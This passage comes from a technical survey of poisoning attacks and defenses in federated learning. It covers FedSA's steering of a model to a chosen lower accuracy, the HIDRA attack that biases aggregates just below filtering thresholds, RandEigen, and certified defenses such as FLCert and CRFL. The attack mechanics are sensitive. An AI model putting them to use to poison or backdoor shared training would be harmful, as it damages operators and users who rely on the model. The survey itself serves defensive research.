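| Clients | 1,000 to 34,000 | 1,200 genuine plus fake ones |
| Malicious clients | real devices under the attacker's control | simulated devices |
| Share the paper treats as realistic | 0.01% to 0.1% | 20% of the genuine clients |
| Attacker's knowledge | the server's rule and the data on compromised devices | the shared models |
| Measure | best accuracy in any round | error of the final model |

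The results of PoisonedFL and of Shejwalkar and colleagues mostly don't conflict, because the smallest share of fake clients in the PoisonedFL experiments was 1%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1% realistic for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Under a norm bound, the attacker's average push per round is proportional to its share of the clients. An attacker with 240 fake clients among 1,440 has a 16.7% share. An attacker with 0.1% would need about 167 times as many rounds to push the model equally far, so what took 100 rounds would take nearly 17,000, even if honest clients undid none of the push.

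The evidence conflicts on how well a norm bound compares with other rules. Shejwalkar and colleagues found no fraction of compromised clients at which more elaborate rules clearly did better. On CIFAR-10, however, PoisonedFL broke the norm bound with 5% fake clients, while Multi-Krum and FLAME still held at that level. The evidence therefore supports using only a norm bound in a system that can keep the attacker's share to about 0.1%, but gives little support for doing so in a system that can't tell real phones from emulators.

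The 5,000-round test doesn't show how a consistent attack would do at 0.1%, because projected gradient ascent isn't designed to keep pushing in the same direction. The estimate of 167 times as many rounds suggests that such an attack would be slow, but it is only a calculation. Shejwalkar and colleagues also measured the damage from one chosen attack, and a different direction might do more harm per unit of distance.

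The two sets of experiments do agree that the number of clients the server picks each round made almost no difference to the attacks under any robust rule, as long as the attacker's share stayed the same.

### Aiming for a small loss

PoisonedFL often damages the model so badly that its owner would have to abandon it. An attacker who wants a competitor to deploy a slightly worse product needs a drop in accuracy small enough to seem normal. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents FedSA, an attack designed to bring the model to a chosen accuracy, such as 10% below the normal level.

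The attacker first obtains a reference model $\tilde w$ with the desired accuracy, for instance by stopping training early. The rest of the method steers the shared model toward it, using sliding mode control, a technique from engineering that keeps a machine on a planned path despite disturbances. Write $e_t = \tilde w - w_t$ for the remaining difference. The planned path is

$$\dot e_t = -k\,e_t - C$$

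where the dot means the rate of change over time and $k$ sets the speed. With $C = 0$, the difference shrinks exponentially. At $k = 0.1$, about 37% of it remains after 10 units of time and 5% after 30. With another value of $C$, the model settles at $\tilde w + C/k$ instead, so the attacker can aim for a different accuracy without preparing a new reference model.

To keep the shared model on this path, the malicious clients change their models at the rate

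$$u_t = \left[\frac{dF}{dw'}\right]^{-1}\Big(k\,e_t + C + h\,\mathrm{sign}(s_t) - \Theta_t\Big)$$

The first two terms are the planned movement. $s_t$ is how far the model has drifted from the path, and the term with the constant $h$ pushes it back. The attacker subtracts $\Theta_t$, the movement that the other clients cause. The factor in front makes up for dilution by dividing by $dF/dw'$, which measures how strongly the aggregate responds to a malicious model $w'$, so a weaker response makes the malicious change larger. An attacker who doesn't know the server's rule estimates the response from recent changes.

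In the main experiments, 5 of 50 clients were malicious. Pan and colleagues tested nine rules, including the norm bound, Multi-Krum, FLTrust and the median, and reported the gap between final and target accuracy as a percentage of the target. The table converts their averages over the nine rules into percentage points. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data | Accuracy without attack | Target | Average miss, in points |
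|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64% to 67% | 60% | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64% to 67% | 50% | 0.8 |
| MNIST | 98% | 90% | 1.5 |
| MNIST | 98% | 80% | 2.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 53% to 57% | 45% | 1.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 53% to 57% | 35% | 0.6 |

This is good evidence that an attacker with a tenth of the clients can hold the damage at a chosen level under any of these rules. The comparison with other attacks is less informative. Pan and colleagues rank attacks by how close they come to the target, so Min-Max ranks worse when it does more harm than the target requires, even though it was not designed to hit a target. FMPA, an earlier controllable attack, is a fairer comparison. Several rules filtered it out, and accuracy then stayed close to normal.

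The guarantee in FedSA's theorem covers only the distance between two sets of parameters. It doesn't predict the accuracy that a given value of $C$ produces, so the attacker has to find that out by trial. The theorem also assumes that the aggregate responds smoothly to a malicious model. Multi-Krum doesn't meet this assumption, because a small change can decide whether the rule selects an update or drops it, but the attack still worked in the experiments.

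The experiments did not test whether an operator would notice a loss of this size. That probably depends on the accuracy the operator expects. Anyone who works with handwritten digits knows that 98% is easy to reach and would question 90%. For a new task with no earlier model for comparison, a company might well accept 60% where 67% was possible, as Shejwalkar and colleagues argue for untargeted attacks in general. FedSA also requires the attacker to control a far larger share of clients than Shejwalkar and colleagues think realistic for phones. The 50-participant setup better fits a group of organizations, where the attacker would have to control five banks or hospitals.

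### The same attack in different experiments

Attacks are hard to compare across papers because the same attack against the same rule can give very different results. Three groups have tested Min-Max on CIFAR-10 with similar shares of malicious clients (20% in two tests and 16.7% in the third). The table gives the attack impact in percentage points.

| Rule | Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | Mouri and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
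|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 31.7 | 20.6 | 10.0 |
| Median | 34.1 | 20.5 | 20.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 38.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 |

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found the most damage, even though they used the most forgiving measure, the best accuracy in any round. Xie and colleagues found the least, although they let the attacker see every honest update. The most likely explanation is again how long the clients train. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's clients mostly trained on a single batch, while Xie and colleagues' clients made a full pass over the data.

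The disagreement is even larger with no defense. With plain averaging, Min-Max lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 60.9 points in the experiments of Xie and colleagues and by 22.1 points in those of Mouri and colleagues.

A benchmark that runs everything under common settings, like the one by Zhang and colleagues, removes this kind of variation. Its results still depend on those settings, which need to resemble the system someone wants to protect.

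*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* changes another common setting by testing defenses without giving the server the number of attackers or their method. Many defenses require that number or rely on an unstated assumption about the method. A rule based on length, for example, relies on attackers changing the length of their updates. In these tests, the attackers may split into groups, with one planting a backdoor while another lowers accuracy, and they may switch attacks between rounds. Every existing defense in the comparison had a serious weakness against at least one attack.

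The paper proposes a server that chooses adaptively among several defenses, which improved both the average and the worst results. However, the paper's own attack, Trapsetter, was also effective against this hybrid defense. Trapsetter steers the shared model to a point close to the normal solution but with poor accuracy.

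## Worst-case bias: how far an accepted update can move the average

Each loss reported so far comes from a particular attack, and a better attack could make it larger. A bound on bias limits how far the server's aggregate can end up from the honest average in a single round, whatever the malicious clients send.

### What a bias bound needs to assume

Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, define the worst-case bias of an aggregation rule as the largest bias that an attacker who controls a fraction $\epsilon$ of the $n$ clients can cause. No rule can limit this bias without some assumption about the honest updates, because otherwise any extreme update could be honest. The usual assumption limits their spread, measured by $\sigma_{\max}^2$, the largest variance of the honest updates along any direction in parameter space. Theorists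 state bias as a multiple of $\sigma_{\max}$.

Even for a single parameter, the multiple can't be much smaller than $\sqrt\epsilon$. Suppose a fifth of the clients report a value 0.0022 higher than the rest. If they are honest, the parameter has an ordinary standard deviation of about 0.001, and the group raises the average by 0.00045. If they are malicious, the average of the honest clients is lower by that amount. The server can't tell which case it is in, so it risks an error of this size whether it keeps the group or drops it. In general, a fraction $\epsilon$ of clients at a distance $s/\sqrt\epsilon$ adds a variance of about $s^2$ and moves the average by $\epsilon \cdot s/\sqrt\epsilon = \sqrt\epsilon\,s$.

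### Small shifts in a million parameters

The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so the attacker can cause this error in all of them at once. If each of $d$ parameters has standard deviation $s$, the errors combine to

$$\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \left(\sqrt\epsilon\,s\right)^2} = s\sqrt{\epsilon d}$$

With a million parameters, $s = 0.001$ and 20% of clients compromised, each parameter moves by only 0.00045, but the whole aggregate moves by 0.45. Honest updates in this example are typically at a distance of 1 from their average, but if their parameters vary independently, their standard deviation along any direction fixed in advance is only 0.001. In that case, the attacker's shift is 450 standard deviations along its own direction. A rule that checks one parameter at a time can't detect this.

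Choudhary and colleagues call rules with the factor $\sqrt d$ weak, and rules without it strong. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Rule | Worst-case bias | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, geometric median | $\sqrt{\epsilon d}\;\sigma_{\max}$ | $nd$ |
| Filtering | $\sqrt{\epsilon}\;\sigma_{\max}$ | $\epsilon n d^3$ |
| No-Regret | $\sqrt{\epsilon}\;\sigma_{\max}$ | $(n+d^3)\,d$ |
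| Sum of squares | $\sqrt{\epsilon}\;\sigma_{\max}$ | polynomial, but too slow beyond about 10 parameters |
| Tukey median | $\sqrt{\epsilon}\;\sigma_{\max}$ | NP-hard, with known methods exponential in $d$ |

### Checking every direction

Strong rules rely on a fact about averages. If two sets of updates share all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of their members, and neither varies much in any direction, their averages differ by at most a small multiple of $\sqrt\epsilon\,\sigma_{\max}$. The server therefore doesn't have to identify the attackers. It only has to find a large set of updates with no excessive variance in any direction. Filtering does this in a loop:

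1. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most.
2. If the variance there is below a threshold $\xi$, it returns the average.
3. Otherwise it lowers the weight of the updates that lie furthest out along that direction and starts again.

The threshold has to be several times the natural variance, or the server would discard honest clients. Theoretical analyses use a factor of 9, and the implementation that Choudhary and colleagues tested uses $\sqrt{20}$, about 4.5.

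The loop is essential because an attacker can evade a single round of filtering. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's divide-and-conquer defense removes outliers along the direction of greatest variance only once, and Choudhary and colleagues describe an attack on it in an appendix. One malicious client sends a decoy at a distance $\beta$ from the average, and the other malicious clients send updates at a distance of $0.02\beta$ in a perpendicular direction. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, the decoy adds about $0.01\beta^2$ to the variance along its direction, and the other 19 add less than $0.0001\beta^2$ along theirs. The server therefore removes the decoy and keeps the rest, which move the average by about $0.004\beta$, and the attacker can make $\beta$ as large as it likes.

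Choudhary and colleagues confirmed this on 1,000 parameters of a CIFAR-10 network in one training step. They wrote their own version of the defense because the original code didn't include it. They didn't try adding a norm bound, which would shorten the decoy and probably weaken the attack considerably.

### HIDRA: the largest shift in every block

Finding the direction of greatest variance normally starts from the covariance matrix, which has an entry for every pair of parameters, so a network with a million parameters would need a trillion entries. Even for 10,000 parameters, the computation takes about 150 seconds on one processor core, according to Choudhary and colleagues. Practical versions of the strong rules therefore cut each update into blocks of 1,000 parameters, apply the rule to each block, and join the results.

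HIDRA, the attack that Choudhary and colleagues propose, first solves the problem for a single block. All malicious clients send the same values, which lie at a distance $a$ from the honest average in the direction of zero. This raises the variance along that line, and the attacker chooses the largest $a$ for which the variance stays within the threshold:

$$a = \sqrt{\frac{\xi - \sigma_{\max}^2}{\epsilon^2 + \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^2}}, \qquad \text{bias} = \epsilon a$$

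At $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\xi = \sqrt{20}\,\sigma_{\max}^2$, $a$ is about $4.5\,\sigma_{\max}$ and the bias is $0.91\,\sigma_{\max}$. The attacker uses the margin the server leaves to protect honest clients, so the variance never exceeds the server's threshold and the server removes nobody.

The attacker then repeats this in every block. The blocks occupy different parameters, so their biases are perpendicular, and $c$ equal biases have a combined length of $\sqrt c$ times one of them. If a million parameters are split into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 with similar variances, the total bias is about 32 times that of a single block. The bias also pulls the aggregate toward zero in each block, so the model learns less from the honest clients, or moves backward if the bias exceeds the length of the honest average.

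Choudhary and colleagues trained small image networks with 320,000 parameters for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1.7 million for CIFAR-10. The data were evenly mixed across 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and each client made five passes over its data per round. The table shows the accuracy loss in percentage points.

| Data | Filtering, attacker sees all updates | Filtering, attacker sees only its own clients' | No-Regret, attacker sees all updates |
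|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 | 86 | 87 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62 | 26 | not run |

In several cases accuracy fell from over 80% to below 10%, while earlier attacks lowered it by less than 5%. Both rules had filtered out every update from an attack designed for the trimmed mean in the 20 rounds tested. No-Regret would have taken several days to train one CIFAR-10 model. Choudhary and colleagues measured the bias in round 10, which they picked arbitrarily. It matched their formula almost exactly and grew with the square root of the number of parameters.

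### Blocks or a loose threshold

The collapse shows that the tested implementations are unsafe, but the use of blocks may not be the main cause. The server used one threshold for all blocks, based on a natural variance of $10^{-5}$, an estimate of the largest variance in any block. That threshold is too loose for blocks where honest updates vary less. In a block with a natural variance of $10^{-7}$, the attacker's shift would be about nine standard deviations of the honest updates.

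Choudhary and colleagues point out that a separate threshold for each block would still let the attacker shift each block by a fixed multiple of its natural spread, so the bias would still grow with the number of blocks. But the shift in the quiet blocks would be much smaller, and they didn't test how much accuracy this would preserve.

The comparison with an undivided update also depends on how many clients take part. If 100 honest clients' deviations from the average are mutually perpendicular, as deviations in a million parameters roughly are, each of their directions holds about a hundredth of the total variance. Roughly the same holds inside each block, which has only a thousandth of the total variance. So $\sigma_{\max}$ for one block is about 1/32 of its value for the whole update, and the 32-fold accumulation across blocks offsets this reduction. In this idealized case, checking blocks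 permits about the same bias as checking the whole update. The full 32-fold increase in bias requires blocks that vary independently and far more clients than parameters, which federated learning of neural networks doesn't offer.

The computational barrier also depends on the number of clients. Choudhary and colleagues note that approximate methods find the direction of greatest variance in about $n^2 d$ operations. With 100 clients and 1.7 million parameters, that is 17 billion operations, compared with about $5 \times 10^{18}$ for the exact calculation. A server could run the approximate method in every round.

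Choudhary and colleagues nevertheless argue that strong rules are inherently slow. They construct a set of updates in which the malicious ones lie along two perpendicular directions, at the same distance from the center as the honest ones. The difference between the plain average and a strong rule's output points toward the malicious updates, and the direction of greatest variance is easy to compute from these. A fast strong rule would therefore give a fast way to find that direction in such sets. This proves that strong rules are slow only if no method finds the direction faster than existing ones, and Choudhary and colleagues say only that they know of none. They suggest randomized defenses as a possible solution.

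### RandEigen

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) follows this suggestion. It proposes a rule called RandEigen, whose running time grows almost in proportion to the input size, $nd$. Two of the three researchers behind HIDRA also worked on the paper.

RandEigen compresses each update by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers. This reduces a network's $d$ parameters to about $100 \ln d$ entries, or 1,250 for a network with 260,000 parameters, and changes the distances between updates by only about 10%. Each compressed entry mixes all the original parameters, so small shifts in every block are still measured together as one large shift. The server estimates the direction of greatest variance in the compressed updates and removes updates at random. The further out an update lies in that direction, the more likely it is to be removed,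 and the furthest one is always removed. The server repeats this until the greatest variance stops changing, so it needs no threshold calculated from clean data. It also stops after $2n\epsilon$ repetitions, or when at most a fraction $1-5\epsilon$ of the updates remains, which is meant to prevent it from removing too many honest clients. At $\epsilon = 0.2$ that fraction is zero, so this last safeguard has no effect.

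The theorem covers compromised fractions up to 1/12 and says that the expected bias is at most

$$\sqrt{20}\left(\frac{2}{\epsilon}+2\right)\sigma_{\max}$$

This limit doesn't include the number of parameters, but it is very loose. It is $116\,\sigma_{\max}$ at $\epsilon = 1/12$ and over $900\,\sigma_{\max}$ at $\epsilon = 1\%$, so the guarantee gets weaker as the fraction of attackers shrinks. This must be an artifact of the proof, since an attacker with fewer clients can't do more damage.

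The theorem's bound is loose compared with how far a single honest update can be from the average. An update at distance $r$ from the average of $m$ honest ones adds at least $r^2/m$ to the variance in its own direction, so $r$ is at most $\sqrt m\,\sigma_{\max}$. With 100 clients, every honest update is within $10\,\sigma_{\max}$ of the average. The theorem's bound on the bias is more than ten times that distance, and it falls below $\sqrt m\,\sigma_{\max}$ only with about 13,500 clients in a round.

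The guarantee for the compression step is also weak for small networks. For each client, the chance that the removal probability is off by more than 0.11 is at most $8/d^{0.225}$. This bound is 48% for the image networks and 12% for a language model with 130 million parameters, so the case for RandEigen rests on its tests. The table gives accuracy in percent under HIDRA, with 20% of clients malicious. The last row is for the language model BERT, which classified film reviews as positive or negative and would get half of them right by guessing.

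| Task | Plain average, no attack | Plain average | Filtering | No-Regret | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 93.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 10.5 | 76.8 |
| Film reviews | 94.5 | 44.8 | 43.7 | 47.1 | 92.7 |

RandEigen took 2 to 3 seconds to combine 100 updates of the image network, compared with more than 30 seconds for Filtering and No-Regret. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. It withstood attacks with a compromised fraction of up to about a third, four times the fraction the theorem covers.

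Lee and colleagues credit RandEigen's resistance to HIDRA both to avoiding blocks and to dropping the fixed threshold. They changed both at once, so their experiment can't show which mattered more. HIDRA is also a weak test of RandEigen, because it is designed to stay just below a threshold that RandEigen doesn't have.

An attacker who knows RandEigen would presumably keep the variance it adds within the natural range. If 20% of clients share a shift of length $a$, they add a variance of $0.16a^2$ in that direction. This reaches $\sigma_{\max}^2$ at $a = 2.5\,\sigma_{\max}$, where the bias is half of $\sigma_{\max}$. In the example of 100 perpendicular deviations of length 1, $\sigma_{\max}$ is 0.1, so the attackers can move the average by 0.05 without creating a direction that varies more than the honest ones. The shift of one standard deviation per parameter that Baruch and colleagues used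 would move a plain average by 0.2, so even an ideal check of every direction would still allow a quarter of that bias.

No one seems to have published an attack designed for RandEigen. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) uses it as the server's rule and calls it the state of the art. *SpectralKrum* (2025) introduces a different defense, based on the directions in which updates vary, and reports that adaptive attackers can imitate both of the properties that defense checks.

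### What no rule can prevent when clients differ

A better algorithm can't remove all of the bias when honest clients have dissimilar data. Suppose 50 clients take part. Forty send the same update $A$, and ten send an update $B$ at a distance of 1 from it. Perhaps the ten are malicious, and the honest average is $A$. Or perhaps the ten are honest clients with unusual data, while ten of the other forty are malicious and copy $A$. In that case the honest clients consist of thirty with $A$ and ten with $B$, and their average lies 0.25 away from $A$. The server receives exactly the same updates in both cases, so whatever it returns is wrong by at least 0.125 in one of them. For $f$ malicious clients among $n$, this argument gives

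$$\text{bias}^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2$$

where $G^2$ is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own average in the second case.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022) that, for some problems, every algorithm leaves an error proportional to the compromised fraction times the average squared difference between clients' gradients, however many rounds it runs. Averaging each client's gradients over several rounds, the idea behind *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, doesn't remove this error, because it reduces only the sampling noise.

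Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) refined the bound in *Robust Distributed Learning*. They let the differences between clients grow with the length of the average gradient, at a rate $B$. The error is then at least proportional to

$$\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

and no algorithm can give any guarantee once the compromised fraction reaches $1/(2+B^2)$. At $B = 0$ this is the familiar limit of one half, but at $B = 2$ it is one sixth. An experiment with 20% attackers and very dissimilar clients may therefore be in a range where no defense can be reliable in the worst case.

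These results concern the hardest problems, and a given data set may be much easier. *Giskard* (2026) presents a system for computing an approximate median under cryptographic protection. In its tests, 25 of 100 parties were attackers who saw every honest update and tuned their attacks to push the aggregate as far as possible from the honest average. The median remained competitive with other robust rules when the parties' data differed moderately. Compressing the updates before a robust rule combines them, as RandEigen does to find outliers, doesn't seem to make matters worse. According to *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026), compression saved time and didn't amplify the effects of dissimilar data, although the defenses reached their limits when 30% of clients were malicious.

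### Why the same bias can do different harm

The HIDRA experiments allow a direct comparison of bias and lost accuracy. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks were the same size and the server used the same threshold for both, so the formula predicts the same bias per block, which is $0.43\,\sigma_{\max}$ with 5% of clients compromised, $0.62\,\sigma_{\max}$ with 10% and $0.91\,\sigma_{\max}$ with 20%. At 5%, Fashion-MNIST had already lost 74 points of accuracy, slightly more than the 70 it lost at 20%, so the damage had probably already reached its maximum. On MNIST, the sharpest drop came only between 10% and 20%. Over the same range, the CIFAR-10 model's loss rose from a little over 20 points to 62, although the bias grew by only about half.

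The effect of a bias depends on its direction and on its size relative to the honest clients' progress. If the honest average has length 0.5, a bias of 0.05 in the opposite direction slows that round by a tenth. Late in training, when the honest average may have shrunk to 0.05, the same bias stops progress. A bias of 0.05 perpendicular to the honest average leaves that progress intact but moves the model sideways, which may or may not be harmful. A bias that points the same way in every round, as PoisonedFL's does, adds up faster than one that keeps changing direction.

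Bias is even worse at predicting whether a backdoor will succeed. A strong rule detects groups of clients who push in the same direction, and most tests of backdoors against strong rules use such groups. Lee and colleagues had 20% of clients run the targeted attack of Bhagoji and colleagues, which succeeded every time under the plain average, 30% of the time under Filtering and 10% under RandEigen. But suppose a single attacker among 30 clients sends an update that lies no further from the average than an honest one. The update adds no more variance in its own direction than an honest client's update adds in its own, so even a perfect check of every direction gives no reason to remove it. It moves the average by about a thirtieth of an update's length.

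Lycklama and colleagues planted a backdoor on rare inputs by repeating pushes not much larger than that over many rounds. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might succeed without biasing any training step much, and leave such attacks to future work. Ruling them out would take a guarantee about the model's predictions rather than about the average.

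## Guaranteed limits on damage, whatever the attacker sends

A certificate proves that the trained model will give a particular input the same label whatever the attacker sends, as long as the attacker stays within stated limits, such as controlling at most 20 clients. A bound on bias doesn't limit the model's answers in this way. Within its limits, a certificate also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas a test only shows what happened under the attacks someone tried.

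The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certificates cover at least $m$ malicious clients. No attack by $m$ clients can reduce accuracy below this figure. When certified accuracy reaches zero, the proof no longer guarantees any accuracy, though an attack may still fail.

### Separate models that vote

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) proposed training many models on different groups of clients and taking a vote among their predictions for each input. In the simplest version, from *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the server assigns each client to one of $N$ groups by hashing its user ID, so no two groups share a client. The server also fixes the random numbers used in training, so a group of honest clients produces exactly the same model whatever happens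 in the other groups.

Suppose there are 100 groups, and for some picture 70 models vote "car", 20 vote "truck" and 10 vote for other labels. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model. At worst, that model switches from "car" to "truck", which narrows the gap by two votes. With 24 malicious clients in 24 different groups, the vote is 46 to 44 and the answer is still "car". With 25 it is a tie, which the server breaks in favor of the label with the lower index. For a winning label with $n_y$ votes and a runner-up with $n_z$, the number of malicious clients that the vote tolerates is

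$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_z - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

The server doesn't need to screen updates. A client that multiplies its update by $10^{20}$ destroys its group's model, but that changes only one vote, and a perfectly disguised update can't change more. The same calculation applies to votes that malicious clients may already have influenced. If a deployed server records a vote of 70 to 20 and at most 24 clients are malicious, the winner would have been the same without them.

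Cao, Jia and Gong's original version draws each group of $k$ clients at random, so a client can belong to several groups. If $m$ of $n$ clients are malicious, the share of all possible groups that contain at least one of them is

$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The answer is safe if the winner's lead, as a share of the votes, is more than twice the share of groups that contain an attacker. With 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and groups of 10, just over 18% of the groups contain an attacker, so the lead has to exceed about 37 percentage points.

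The table shows certified accuracy for both versions. The activity data come from the phone sensors of 30 people, and the model predicts whether a person is walking, standing or doing one of four other activities.

| Groups | Data | Malicious clients | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random groups of 10 | MNIST | 20 of 1,000 | 88% |
| 500 random groups of 10 | MNIST, very uneven | 10 of 1,000 | 83% |
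| 500 random groups of 10 | MNIST | 61 of 1,000 | 0% |
| All 435 pairs | Activity | 9 of 30 | 0% |
| 500 separate groups | MNIST, even | 100 of 1,000 | 81% |
| 500 separate groups | MNIST, uneven | 100 of 1,000 | at most 74% |

The two zeros follow from the formula and don't depend on how good the models are. With 9 attackers among 30 people, more than half of the pairs contain an attacker, so even a unanimous vote proves nothing. On MNIST, the server can't train a model for every possible group of 10, so it estimates the vote from 500 groups. If those vote unanimously, then at the required level of confidence about 97% of all possible groups would agree, which is enough to tolerate up to 60 attackers.

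Cao, Jia and Gong also proved that their limit is tight. For any vote, there is some training method for which one malicious client beyond the limit would change the answer or produce a tie. A better certificate must therefore use facts about the particular training method, which both papers leave to future work.

The two versions scale differently with the number of clients. With separate groups, the vote can tolerate at most half as many malicious clients as there are groups, however many honest clients take part. Tolerating 100,000 compromised phones out of a billion, or 0.01%, would take at least 200,000 groups, each with its own model. With random groups, the guarantee depends on the share of clients that are malicious. If each group has 1,000 phones, about 9.5% of the groups would contain at least one of the attacker's phones, and a lead of a little over 19 percentage points in the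 vote would be enough. Five hundred such groups would use at most 500,000 of the billion phones, but the guarantee doesn't require every client to take part.

### The price of the vote

Each model learns from a small part of the data. With 500 groups on MNIST, a group has two clients on average, or about 120 images. Cao, Zhang and colleagues found that using more groups tolerates more attackers but reduces accuracy when there is no attack. In the *PoisonedFL* experiments without an attack, FLCert's error rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than that of a plain average on MNIST and 3.7 points higher on CIFAR-10.

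Voting need not add to clients' training work. On unevenly divided MNIST, each client took part in 100 rounds, the same as in ordinary training, and certified accuracy with 100 attackers was already 73%. But the server has to store 500 models and run all of them for every prediction. Cao, Zhang and colleagues consider this manageable because the models can be compressed and run in parallel. Running them all would be harder on a phone that has to predict the next word as someone types.

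A guarantee that 24 malicious clients can't change an answer also prevents 24 honest clients from changing it, so knowledge that few clients have can be lost without average accuracy showing it. Suppose only ten clients have photographs of a certain airline's planes. With separate groups, at most ten of the 100 models learn from these photographs, and the others can outvote them. Krum has the same problem with the WOW planes, but here it follows directly from the guarantee.

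The certificate is also weakest for tail targets, where backdoors work best. Cao, Zhang and colleagues report similar certified accuracy for ordinary images and for images with a trigger, because a small trigger usually doesn't change the prediction of a model trained on honest data. But on tail targets, those models may already predict different labels, and when the leading label is only narrowly ahead, the certificate tolerates few attackers.

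### How far real attacks fall short of the limit

The certificate assumes the worst case, in which every corrupted model votes for the runner-up. Real attacks are often less precise. If attackers only ruin their groups' models, so that those models guess among ten labels, a lead of 70 votes to 20 lasts until about 50 models are ruined, twice the certified number. A backdoor can get closer to the worst case because all the corrupted models vote for the same label. But if that label has no honest votes, the attacker still needs 35 corrupted models to tie with a label that started with 70 votes.

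In tests with a known untargeted attack and a known backdoor on MNIST, FLCert did better than a single model when there were many attackers. With few or no attackers, the single model usually did as well or better. FLTrust was the exception because it resisted both attacks with or without FLCert's voting.

FLCert's collapse under PoisonedFL doesn't contradict the theorem, because the attacker had 240 fake clients and a vote among separate groups would need at least 480 models to tolerate that many. Min-Max, with the same number of fake clients, hardly raised the error rate on MNIST. Damage beyond the certified limit can therefore be almost nothing or almost total, depending on the attack.

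### CRFL: a limit on the size of the trigger

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies a single shared model instead of training hundreds. After each round, the server shrinks the whole model, rather than the individual updates, to a maximum length and adds random noise to every parameter. When training ends, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes their majority vote on each input. If poisoning has moved the parameters only a little compared with the noise, copies of the poisoned model behave almost like copies of the clean one, so a clear majority can't change.

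The certificate limits the size of the change that the attacker makes to each poisoned training example. For a single attacker, and leaving out a factor that is practically 1 in their experiments, the largest change it tolerates is

$$\text{radius} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2\,L\,a\,\gamma\,\tau\,\eta\,r}\,\sqrt{-\ln\!\left(1-\left(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\right)^2\right)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise, $L$ measures how strongly training reacts to a change in the data, $a$ is the attacker's weight in the average, $\gamma$ the boosting factor, $\tau$ the number of training steps, $\eta$ the client's learning rate, and $r$ the share of poisoned examples. The vote shares of the winner and the runner-up are $p_A$ and $p_B$.

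In the MNIST experiment, one of 20 clients poisons 5% of its images and boosts its update tenfold in a single round. With a vote of 70% to 10%, the formula gives a radius of about 1.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1 and turning two white is a change of length 1.41, so the certificate covers a trigger of only one such pixel. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the radius stays just under 2, which covers three pixels. The trigger that McGaughey and colleagues used, a white square of 3 by 3 pixels, has length 3, so it falls outside even this larger radius.

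More noise lets the guarantee cover larger triggers but lowers accuracy. Most of that loss comes from the noise added during training, and the vote among noisy copies adds little. Adding clients helps because each attacker has less weight in the average.

The proof requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which simple models have but deep networks lack, and Xie, Chen and colleagues tested it on logistic regression. The value of $L$ in their experiments covers only the change to the picture, although their attacker changes the label too. The most serious restriction is that the attacker chooses $\gamma$ and $r$. Boosting by 100 instead of 10 cuts the radius to a tenth, and the certificate has to assume a boosting factor in advance. Cao, Zhang and colleagues therefore give CRFL a certified accuracy of 0 if even one client can change its data without limit.

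Noise can still stop attacks that the proof doesn't cover, but it greatly reduces the model's accuracy. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against a backdoor attack called F3BA. Noise strong enough to stop the attack in most rounds cut the model's accuracy on the main task by nearly half.

### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy, which FLAME's theorem also relies on, can limit what a malicious client does to a trained model. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) derived robustness certificates from this limit in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*. The server clips each client's update to a fixed length and adds noise to the sum. One client's entire contribution can then change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance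 $\delta$. For $k$ clients, the factor is $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

Because training is random, the certificate applies to the model's average confidence over many training runs. If the average confidence is $F_A$ for the top label and $F_B$ for the runner-up, the top label stays the same for any number of malicious clients below

$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{F_A\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

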